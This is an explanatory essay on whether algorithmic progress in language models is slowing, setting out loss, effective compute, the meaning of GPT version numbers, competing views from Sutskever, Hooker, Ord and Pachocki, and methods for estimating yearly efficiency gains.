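# Is algorithmic progress in language models slowing toward a limit? The gap between GPT generations and the consequences for national competition

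## What algorithmic progress is, and what slowing would mean

Algorithmic progress is improvement in artificial intelligence that comes from better methods and data rather than more computing power. In language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it lets developers reach a given level of performance with less computation than before. Researchers disagree about whether it is slowing and whether a limit is near. The answer matters for competition between countries because if the leaders run out of new methods, followers who copy the old ones may catch up, unless the leaders also have more computing power.

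Outsiders long had little direct evidence, because developers rarely published how well their models performed at the end of the first training stage. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released such measurements for its models since GPT-3.5 in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of its rival Anthropic, responded in December with a curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both men write about a quantity called loss.

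### Prediction, loss and the stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, the first and largest training stage, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this step across a huge body of text and code. The result is a base model.

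Loss is the average error of these predictions on text that the model has not seen. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If a model gave the right token 90% in one place and 10% in another, the errors are 0.11 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.20. A model that gave 50% both times has a loss of 0.69, which is lower because the error rises steeply when the right token gets a low probability. Raising the number e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. The second model has a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers call the loss that even a perfect predictor would have the irreducible loss.

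Pachocki treats prediction and compression as the same skill. A program that can predict which tokens are likely can give them short codes and so store the text in fewer bits. Losses are comparable only if measured on the same test text, split into tokens in the same way. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggesting that laboratories may need to report bits per byte of text to get around differences in tokens.

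Post-training is everything that developers do to a base model after its initial training. In fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Reinforcement learning has produced reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computation per answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls using this extra computation "inference-time scaling", and says that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

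Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about how much post-training adds. Pachocki describes it as a way to elicit abilities latent in the base model, which would mean that loss tracks the main source of new abilities. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants, in which case loss leaves out a good part of their new abilities. Still, Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, and Pachocki likewise concedes that step-by-step reasoning raises capability drastically without lowering the loss. A stall in loss therefore means that pretraining has stalled, but products can continue to improve.

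### Compute-efficiency gain and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1e25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

Which operations to count is less settled. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* says fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest ordinary case. At those levels, including it hardly matters, but the European Union's AI Act suggests counting all training activity before deployment. The paper's figures date from before developers used large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, and a figure for pretraining alone can now miss a substantial part of the total.

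A better method moves the relation between compute and performance. Suppose that an old method needs 3e25 FLOP to reach a certain loss and that a new one reaches the same loss with 1e25. The compute-efficiency gain is the ratio of the two:

3e25 ÷ 1e25 = 3

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. If the developer now uses the new method in a run four times larger, of 4e25 FLOP, the effective compute is

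4e25 × 3 = 1.2e26 FLOP

That is 12 times the effective compute of a 1e25 run with the old method. A factor of 4 came from more computation and a factor of 3 from the better method. The developer could instead have used the better method to match the old performance with a third of the computation. Frontier laboratories usually prefer the larger run, but a follower with fewer chips may care more about the savings.

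Algorithmic progress is the growth of this efficiency over time. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that the word "algorithmic" is somewhat misleading. Developers also cut the compute they need by filtering their training text, changing the mix of sources, or having a stronger model write some of the text. Estimates that compare finished models usually cannot separate these improvements from changes to the network's design, so they count both.

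The worked example assumes that the threefold gain found at 1e25 FLOP still holds at 4e25, but some gains depend on scale. If the new method's advantage grew to fivefold in the larger run, effective compute would be 2e26 FLOP, or 20 times the starting point, without any further invention. An observer who ignored this scale dependence would mistake the effect of a larger budget for a new discovery.

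Slower algorithmic progress need not halt AI progress, because effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency also tripled every year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year. If the efficiency gain fell to 1.5-fold, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year, as long as developers kept buying enough chips to sustain the growth in training compute.

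### Why a GPT number is not a unit

GPT stands for "generative pretrained transformer", and a transformer is the network design these models use. The number after it is part of a product name that OpenAI chooses at release. No outside rule sets how much compute, how low a loss or how large a gain in ability a model needs to count as a new generation.

OpenAI has given new GPT numbers to quite different kinds of change. GPT-4.5 scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, but its number rose by only half. GPT-5 got a whole new number, yet SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, claims in *rl environments and rl for science* that the GPT-5 series uses the same base model as GPT-4o, as do the reasoning models o1 and o3, which have no GPT number. This fits OpenAI's published losses, in which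 thezvi finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. If so, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came mainly from post-training, while the smaller step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 brought a better base model.

Marketing also affects when a company announces a new generation. A company has reason to announce one when a rival has just released a model, and to hold back a version number that the public expects to mark a large improvement. How much each generation improves on the last therefore depends on whether one compares base models by their loss, training runs by their compute, or finished products by what they can do.

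### Two yardsticks for finished models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number for general capability, according to Epoch AI's overview page for the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* describes the method, which resembles one used in educational testing. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, so Epoch can compare old and new models even when the old tests have become too easy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

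The time horizon is a measure from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons (2026)* puts GPT-4's time horizon at about 4 minutes. METR (2026), a note on the measure's limitations, corrects the misreading that the time horizon is how long a model can work alone. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks.

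Neither yardstick measures algorithmic progress directly. Both rise when a developer buys more chips, and both register post-training, which loss leaves out.

### What people mean by slowing

People use "slowing" for at least three patterns of growth. The table gives invented figures for each, in which efficiency starts at 1 and triples in the first year.

| Year | Constant rate | Falling rate, no ceiling | Falling rate, ceiling at 9 |
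|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 27 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 81 | 9.9 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 243 | 12.3 | 8.4 |

If the rate of progress is constant, efficiency triples every year. The rate doesn't slow, but someone who expected it to accelerate may still call this a slowdown. So may someone who looks only at the loss, because each tripling of effective compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

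In the other two columns, the yearly gain shrinks. Without a ceiling, the logarithm of the gain falls to a half, a third, a quarter and then a fifth of its first-year value. The sum of these fractions grows without limit as the series continues, so efficiency eventually passes every level. With the ceiling, the logarithm of the gain halves each year. The sum of one, a half, a quarter and so on approaches two without reaching it, so efficiency approaches 3 × 3 = 9 without reaching it, and this level is called an asymptote.

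The two columns with falling rates are identical for two years. After three they differ by about a tenth, far less than the uncertainty in published estimates of efficiency, so someone with only the early figures could tell that growth had slowed but not whether it had a limit. By year ten, efficiency is 25 on the path without a limit and just under 9 on the path with one. Even without a limit, efficiency doesn't pass 100 until year 37.

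The same difficulty arises with real data, and it can hide a slowdown altogether. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. Growth on such a curve speeds up until a turning point, then slows toward a ceiling. The fit puts the turning point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. METR fits an exponential, which has a constant growth rate and no ceiling, and sees no evidence of slowing. It distrusts the S-curve because the early part looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

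The S-curve fitted the measured horizons more closely than METR's curve, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, but this proves little because the two curves were fitted differently. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, where the few longest values dominate, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early models more weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and that data alone cannot rule out either pattern. To support a plateau, they also argue that base models were no longer improving quickly, that the arrival of reasoning kept the overall horizon growing for a time, and that growth would end without another such breakthrough.

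## Three views: slowing, steady and accelerating

Most people in this debate accept that language models are still improving. They disagree about whether methods will keep improving as fast as they have in recent years, and they often confuse this with whether scaling (training with more computation) still yields worthwhile gains. Most of those who expect a slowdown argue that scaling now yields smaller gains. That could be true even if methods are improving as fast as ever, and some of the same people expect new methods to matter more from now on.

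### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's early models led people to expect a leap with every new number. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the training compute as about 4e21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3e23 for GPT-3 and 2e25 for GPT-4, which is roughly a 70-fold increase at each step. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* reports a remark by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team that, within the company, a whole GPT number stood for a hundredfold increase in compute. That convention explains why GPT-4.5, which had a tenfold increase, went up by only half a number.

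In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI staff had seen a smaller improvement with Orion, the company's next large model, than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Other headlines declared scaling dead. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year to start his own company, told Reuters that researchers were "back in the age of wonder and discovery". The essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes him to show how far opinion had turned, but argues that it was too early to declare scaling dead.

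OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to general disappointment. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. Bengio and colleagues point out that GPT-4.5 had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, but OpenAI discontinued it anyway. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, the writer Gwern proposes reserving the term "diminishing returns" for results worse than those laws predict, because the laws already imply that each further gain costs more. By that definition GPT-4.5 does not show diminishing returns, but it does show that a company may not find a predicted gain worth the price.

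GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and critics saw it as confirming the slowdown. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argued that anyone could see the leaps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 without a benchmark, whereas the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took careful measurement to detect. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, relays this argument and calls the pattern the textbook definition of diminishing returns. However, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Another hundredfold increase would have required about 1e27 FLOP. OpenAI did not make that increase, so GPT-5 cannot show what it would have brought.

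OpenAI's published losses have since begun to fall again, starting with GPT-5.3, which is evidence against the idea that pretraining had hit a permanent wall. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, doubts this but does not rule it out. If the fall is real, the stall of 2023 to 2025 was a pause at one company, though it could still have been an early sign of later limits.

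### The case for slowing

Sutskever gave the fullest version of the case in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published the transcript as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever divides the field's history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling because it was a safe way to spend money. They knew that adding compute and data to a known recipe would produce a better model, whereas a research project might produce nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He concludes that the field has returned to research, "just with big computers".

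His deeper complaint is that models generalise poorly, meaning that they struggle to apply what they have learned to unfamiliar problems. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and wins. Another student does nearly as well after 100 hours, and will probably have the better career. He suspects that developers make the problem worse by designing reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble the public benchmarks, which would explain why models score so well on tests and still make elementary mistakes in practical work.

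Sutskever expects the present approach to "go some distance and then peter out", though companies may still earn enormous revenue from it. He thinks a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. These predictions don't imply that new methods will stop coming. He founded his company, Safe Superintelligence, to look for a different way of training, so he has a stake in the claim that the existing one will run out.

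Sara Hooker, a former vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, reaches a similar conclusion from the record of small models. Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* gives the example of Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B. Aya 23, another model with 8 billion parameters, beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. According to Dubach, Hooker found the same pattern in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. She attributes the gains to techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions and distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one. She also objects that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss and predict performance on actual tasks poorly.

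Hooker's examples show poor returns from size alone, but they also show fast algorithmic progress. If a new model with 8 billion parameters beats an older one with 180 billion, methods and data must have improved a great deal in between. Parameter counts do exaggerate the saving, since developers often train small models on more text. Hooker comes closer to predicting a limit in Kahn's (2026) interview, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, where she says that most laboratories won't quadruple the size of their models each year because of "saturation in the architecture". Like Sutskever, she has a commercial interest, since her new company, Adaption Labs, is betting on models that adapt to a task without expensive retraining.

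Ord has made the most quantitative case. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. If error falls as a fixed power of compute, that power must be about −0.05:

1,000,000^(−0.05) ≈ 0.5

A step of 70 times, like those between the early GPT models, then removes about a fifth of the remaining error:

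70^(−0.05) ≈ 0.81

The next step must also be 70 times larger to remove a fifth of what is left. This scaling relationship has held over many orders of magnitude, but Ord calls it bad because in most fields people would take the need for such steep increases as a sign that an approach was failing.

Reasoning models seemed to offer a way around the problem. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord examined two charts OpenAI released for o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, against the logarithm of compute. Using 100 times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half as steep, so Ord estimates that reinforcement learning alone would need 10,000 times more compute to raise the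 score from 20% to 80%.

From there he calculates how much more compute it would take to produce a gain the size of a GPT generation. Each of the early generations used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Past estimates suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times more compute per answer to get the same benefit. Getting it through reinforcement learning takes twice as many factors of ten, so reinforcement learning compute would have to grow about 1,000,000-fold.

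Developers could afford the first increases in reinforcement learning compute because they started from almost nothing. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. Raising it tenfold takes the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining cost, an increase of 9%. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase takes the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining cost, making the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. In October 2025, Ord thought the leading laboratories were approaching that point. He expected cheap gains from reinforcement learning to end after perhaps one more tenfold increase.

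That would leave longer reasoning as the main way to turn compute into performance. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, attributes most of the recent improvement to it, but the developer has to pay for it again with every answer. Longer reasoning may also bring diminishing returns. According to *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), if doubling the training compute can make up for halving the compute per answer, then exponential growth in either brings similarly diminishing returns.

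*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) opened these arguments to questions on 2 February 2026. In it, Ord predicted that progress would slow only a little in 2026 and appreciably in 2027 or later, because developers still had some room to expand reinforcement learning and large deliveries of chips were on the way. Continued progress during 2026 is therefore consistent with his prediction. He also allowed that someone might find a new way to scale.

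### The case for steady progress

Those who expect steady progress put more weight on the long record of efficiency gains. Epoch AI's best-known estimate is that efficiency rose about threefold a year for language models built between 2012 and 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold. On this view, the gains come from many improvements to methods and data, and when one technique stops producing gains, another takes its place.

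Even at a steady rate of progress, each generation can look smaller because companies release models more often. If better methods triple efficiency every year, they multiply it by 27 over three years but by only about 1.3 over three months. Users who compare a new release with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 may be comparing a few months of work with nearly three years of it.

The growth in compute between generations also shrank, for practical reasons. You, the Epoch AI analyst, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more, tying up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. In the same Transformer article, the analyst calls it unrealistic to release a model a hundred times larger every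 two years, because capacity would have to grow tenfold a year. A three-year interval would need roughly fivefold growth a year, which is ambitious but might be feasible. Developers also had less reason to attempt such a large run because reinforcement learning had given them a cheaper way to improve their models.

This account of GPT-5 is more convincing than the claim that scaling had stopped working, because it explains why OpenAI never tried the larger run. Epoch AI's researchers also forecast that GPT-6 would use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's falling losses in 2026 fit that forecast, although a model's loss is not enough to determine how much compute it used.

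Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also answers Ord directly. It accepts that reinforcement learning improves models largely by letting them reason for longer, but disputes how long the extra cost will last. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens of output to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the top of that range, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

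Part of that saving comes from better chips and cheaper ways of running models, so it doesn't measure algorithmic progress in training. Epoch AI warns that small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the trend may overstate their ability. Still, falling costs weaken Ord's conclusion that longer reasoning will remain an expensive substitute for better training.

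The 10,000-fold figure rests on even weaker evidence. Ord read it from charts with few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. In one experiment that Epoch AI cites, a newer reinforcement-learning method improved more than twice as steeply with compute as a common older one. This shows that the slope depends on the method, though the result may not hold for the largest models because the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise when reinforcement learning was a tiny part of its costs. Ord's estimate may therefore describe an early, inefficient version of the technique.

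Epoch AI's researchers don't all expect the same rate of progress. Josh You, who explained GPT-5 by a shortage of chips, also projected in 2025 that progress in reasoning models would slow significantly, according to *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. But Epoch AI's overall capability index has risen faster since early 2024 than it did before. "Steady" describes the organisation's long-run estimate of efficiency better than its view of AI progress as a whole.

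Some of the dispute with Ord disappears when growth in compute is considered separately from gains in efficiency. In *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a critic assumes that total spending on AI stops growing faster than the economy. Even then, better methods would multiply effective compute by about 3 a year and better chips by 1.4, for a combined factor of 4.2, or a tenfold increase every 1.6 years. Ord replied that this was close to his own thinking, and that he expects the boost from growing compute to weaken substantially unless someone finds a new approach to scaling. He and his critic can therefore agree that AI progress will slow somewhat without agreeing that algorithmic progress will slow.

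The critic assumes that the factor of 3 would hold if compute grew more slowly. That is doubtful if some efficiency gains appear only in larger training runs, or if researchers need more chips each year to test their ideas.

### The case for acceleration

Jakub Pachocki's claim that progress will speed up became more specific over 2026. In April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, he told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow" and that he expected significant improvements soon and "extremely significant" ones in the medium term. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model as the product of two years of research and "a beginning point". The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* suggests they were probably confident because GPT-5.5 could become the base for a new series of reasoning models, as GPT-4o had been for the last.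 At that point the public had little evidence beyond the statements of two executives whose company was selling the model.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, Pachocki reports that the company had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. With a new model whose loss was about 0.76, it suddenly began to get one important result after another. Pachocki thinks the same could happen in pretraining research. Deep learning researchers have often overlooked simple insights for years, and a sufficiently capable model might find the ones they are still missing. He writes that the field could conceivably see "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027.

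The comparison with mathematics is the weakest part of this argument. A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, and a computer can check a formal proof automatically. But researchers with a new idea for pretraining have to train models with it, often at several sizes, to find out whether the advantage lasts. More ideas will not produce an avalanche if there are too few chips to test them. Pachocki concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments, and by saying "conceivably" he presents the claim as a possibility to prepare for rather than a prediction.

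OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, but he attributes most of the fall to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation. He reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of only the most recent models. The 2026 figures therefore support the claim that pretraining sped up at OpenAI, but give much less support to the claim that AI caused it, which the avalanche depends on.

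Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, summarizes the expected feedback loop in three steps, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog, thezvi: clever ideas lower the loss, a lower loss means a better model, and better models are better at finding clever ideas. Mowshowitz accepts the logic but questions how much of the leap in mathematics came from the lower loss. Many other parts of the models improved over the same period, so the loss could have fallen as mathematical ability rose without causing the rise. For the loop to accelerate progress, each round's gains would also have to outpace any increase in the difficulty of finding the next idea, which Barak's three steps don't guarantee.

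Signs of acceleration at Anthropic were ambiguous in the spring of 2026. The company released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5 and introduced the much stronger Mythos two months later. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. Outside analysts converted the same data to Epoch AI's scale and found that Mythos fit the existing industry-wide trend. Both findings can be right if Anthropic had been behind and was catching up. Todd thought the jump most likely came from either this catch-up or an unusually large training run, and that AI had not yet made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to account for it.

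Whether progress appears to be speeding up also depends on the starting point. Epoch AI dates the faster trend in its capability index from early 2024, so by that measure AI progress had already accelerated when newspapers were reporting that it was reaching a limit. But the index also reflects post-training and larger budgets, so the faster trend may not come from better pretraining methods.

### Where the views overlap

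In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to agree with Marcus when he said he would bet that there is an undiscovered architecture that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, an earlier design for processing text). Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* presents this as a retreat. Altman had ridiculed Marcus's 2022 argument that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with human-level ability across most tasks. Fourteen months before the March remark, Altman had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

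Marcus is right that the two statements differ in tone, and that Altman did not claim to have found the new architecture. But Marcus's headline goes further than Altman's words. Altman said there was a large discovery to be made and advised people to look for it, apparently with the help of AI. He did not say that AGI was impossible without it. Someone who expects progress to accelerate could say the same thing, because a new architecture on that scale would be an enormous jump in algorithmic progress. Marcus also counts Mark Zuckerberg's delay of a Meta model as a sign of lost faith in scaling, but companies postpone models for many reasons.

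Sutskever, Hooker, Altman and Pachocki all believe that better ideas could take the field further than the present recipe with more chips. Sutskever wants a new recipe, Hooker wants models that adapt more efficiently, and Altman and Pachocki expect major discoveries in architecture or pretraining. They disagree about how soon someone will find the better ideas and whether today's models are good enough to help. Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years for a human-like learner and Pachocki's forecast of 2027 for a possible avalanche concern different events, so both could come true.

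Pachocki and those who expect a slowdown also agree that the loss may flatten, but they interpret this differently. Those who expect a slowdown would take it as a sign that the returns on scaling were running out. Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow as the loss nears its unknown floor, but thinks each small reduction there will bring a larger gain in ability. Settling the disagreement would therefore also require measuring what the later models can do.

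### Where the views part

The three views differ on six points, and few people hold every position in a single column of the table. Ord, for example, expects weaker returns from compute but does not dispute a steady rate of efficiency gains.

| Point of dispute | Slowing | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate of efficiency gains | Past rates reflect cheap gains that are running out | Around three- or fourfold a year, with no clear decline | Higher in 2026, and likely to rise further |
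| Source of the gains | One-off steps, such as the first large use of reinforcement learning | A stream of improvements to methods and data | Long-term pretraining research, with a growing contribution from AI |
| Nearness of limits | Good text is finite and present designs are saturating | Shortages of chips are temporary, and new techniques replace exhausted ones | The floor for loss is unknown, and major discoveries remain |
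| Size of generation gaps | Shrinking since GPT-4 | Smaller because releases are closer together and compute grew less between them | Growing again in pretraining since GPT-5.3 |
| Worth of a gain | Benchmark scores overstate practical ability | An expensive ability soon becomes cheap | A small fall in loss can bring new abilities |
| Pace of research | A better recipe may take years to find | Researchers have found new approaches before and can do so again | AI could find overlooked ideas much faster than people have |

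## How fast efficiency has improved

Most central estimates of the gain in training efficiency fall between threefold and twentyfold a year. The error bars on the estimates Epoch AI has collected are much wider, ranging from about 1.1-fold, which would be almost no progress, to 300-fold.

A few researchers have retrained old and new designs side by side, but most estimates are observational. They use the training compute, ability and release date of existing models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the calculation to the way economists measure productivity. Economists subtract the growth from extra capital and labour, and treat the remainder as technical progress. AI researchers subtract the improvement from extra compute, so any error in how much improvement they attribute to compute carries over into their estimate of algorithmic progress.

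### Fixing a capability level

One method tracks the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers choose a narrow band of scores, because few models score exactly the same. They find the earliest model in the band whose training compute they can estimate, then look for later models in the band that used less compute than any before them. They fit a line to the logarithm of compute against release date, and its slope gives the rate of improvement.

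Suppose four invented models fall in the same band.

| Release date | Training compute (FLOP) | New low? |
|---|---:|---|
| January 2023 | 1e25 | Starting point |
| January 2024 | 2.5e24 | Yes |
| July 2024 | 5e24 | No |
| January 2025 | 6.25e23 | Yes |

The July 2024 model is excluded because it used more compute than a model released six months earlier. Across the other three, compute fell 16-fold in two years, a fourfold efficiency gain each year.

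This method requires no theory of how compute produces ability, but each line is based on only a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied it to ten bands of 6 to 12 models each. The estimated gain was threefold a year in one band and 400-fold in the next, with a median of about tenfold.

The worst errors in estimating efficiency gains come from comparing models released close together. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell fivefold every month, they would fall about 244 million-fold in a year. It is much more likely that xAI used more compute than it needed, which would make progress look fast even if algorithms had not improved between the two releases.

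### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The other method starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, E the irreducible loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to real models. A larger model shrinks the middle term, and more data shrinks the last one.

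The formula has no place for better methods, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the release date. A later model then counts as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. Two of the researchers had earlier used the same approach for programs that classify images. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up. If better methods double the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of data every 12 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months:

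1 ÷ (1/24 + 1/12) = 8

A simplified example using only compute shows how the time term separates the effect of methods from the effect of scale. Suppose the loss is 1.5 + C^(−0.1), where C is effective compute in units of 1e22 FLOP.

| Invented model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2020 | 1e22 | 2.50 |
| B | 2020 | 1e23 | 2.29 |
| C | 2022 | 1e22 | 2.29 |

Models A and B date from the same year, so the difference between them shows the effect of ten times more compute. Model C used as much compute as A but matches B. Two years of better methods therefore had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, which is about 3.2-fold a year because 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly 10.

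The fit can also use models that reached a loss no earlier model had reached. A 2022 model trained with 1e23 FLOP should have a loss of 2.13. If it does, that supports the same estimate, even if no older model reached that loss. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that the method in effect averages over many performance levels. However, the method needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

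### Estimates from training compute

The most quoted figure, threefold, comes from Ho and colleagues. They collected more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231, which were released between 2012 and 2023 and span more than eight orders of magnitude in compute. They measured loss on Wikipedia articles and Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. To compare about 90 versions of the formula, they left out one model at a time and predicted its loss from the rest.

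The original paper's preferred estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of 2.7-fold a year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). The researcher Parker Whitfill later noticed a bug in the code, which according to Epoch AI changed the numbers little. Epoch AI now gives the result as threefold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold on updated data. The central estimate has changed little, but the upper bound is about ten times the original one.

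If the original rate held throughout, better methods between 2014 and 2023 were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues did not observe even a 10,000-fold saving anywhere in their dataset, partly because nobody trained the early designs at that scale. They warn that the trend doesn't show that a tiny modern model could match a huge old one.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho also led, replaced loss with a capability score built from 38 benchmarks and 179 models. To find out what compute alone is worth, the researchers looked inside three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family had four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. On average, each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of compute raised capability by 0.168 units. Among leading models, capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing one by the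 other converts the improvement back into compute:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This sixfold estimate depends heavily on which model family is used to set the value of compute. Llama gives a gain of about fivefold a year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

Other statistical choices matter as much. A simple regression on compute and release date gave a 20-fold improvement a year, with a 95% interval of 7-fold to 40-fold. When the researchers estimated the value of compute from all models instead of single families, they got 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold a year, depending on which models they counted as leading. They expect these estimates to be too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the calculation counts some of the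 gain from better methods as an effect of compute.

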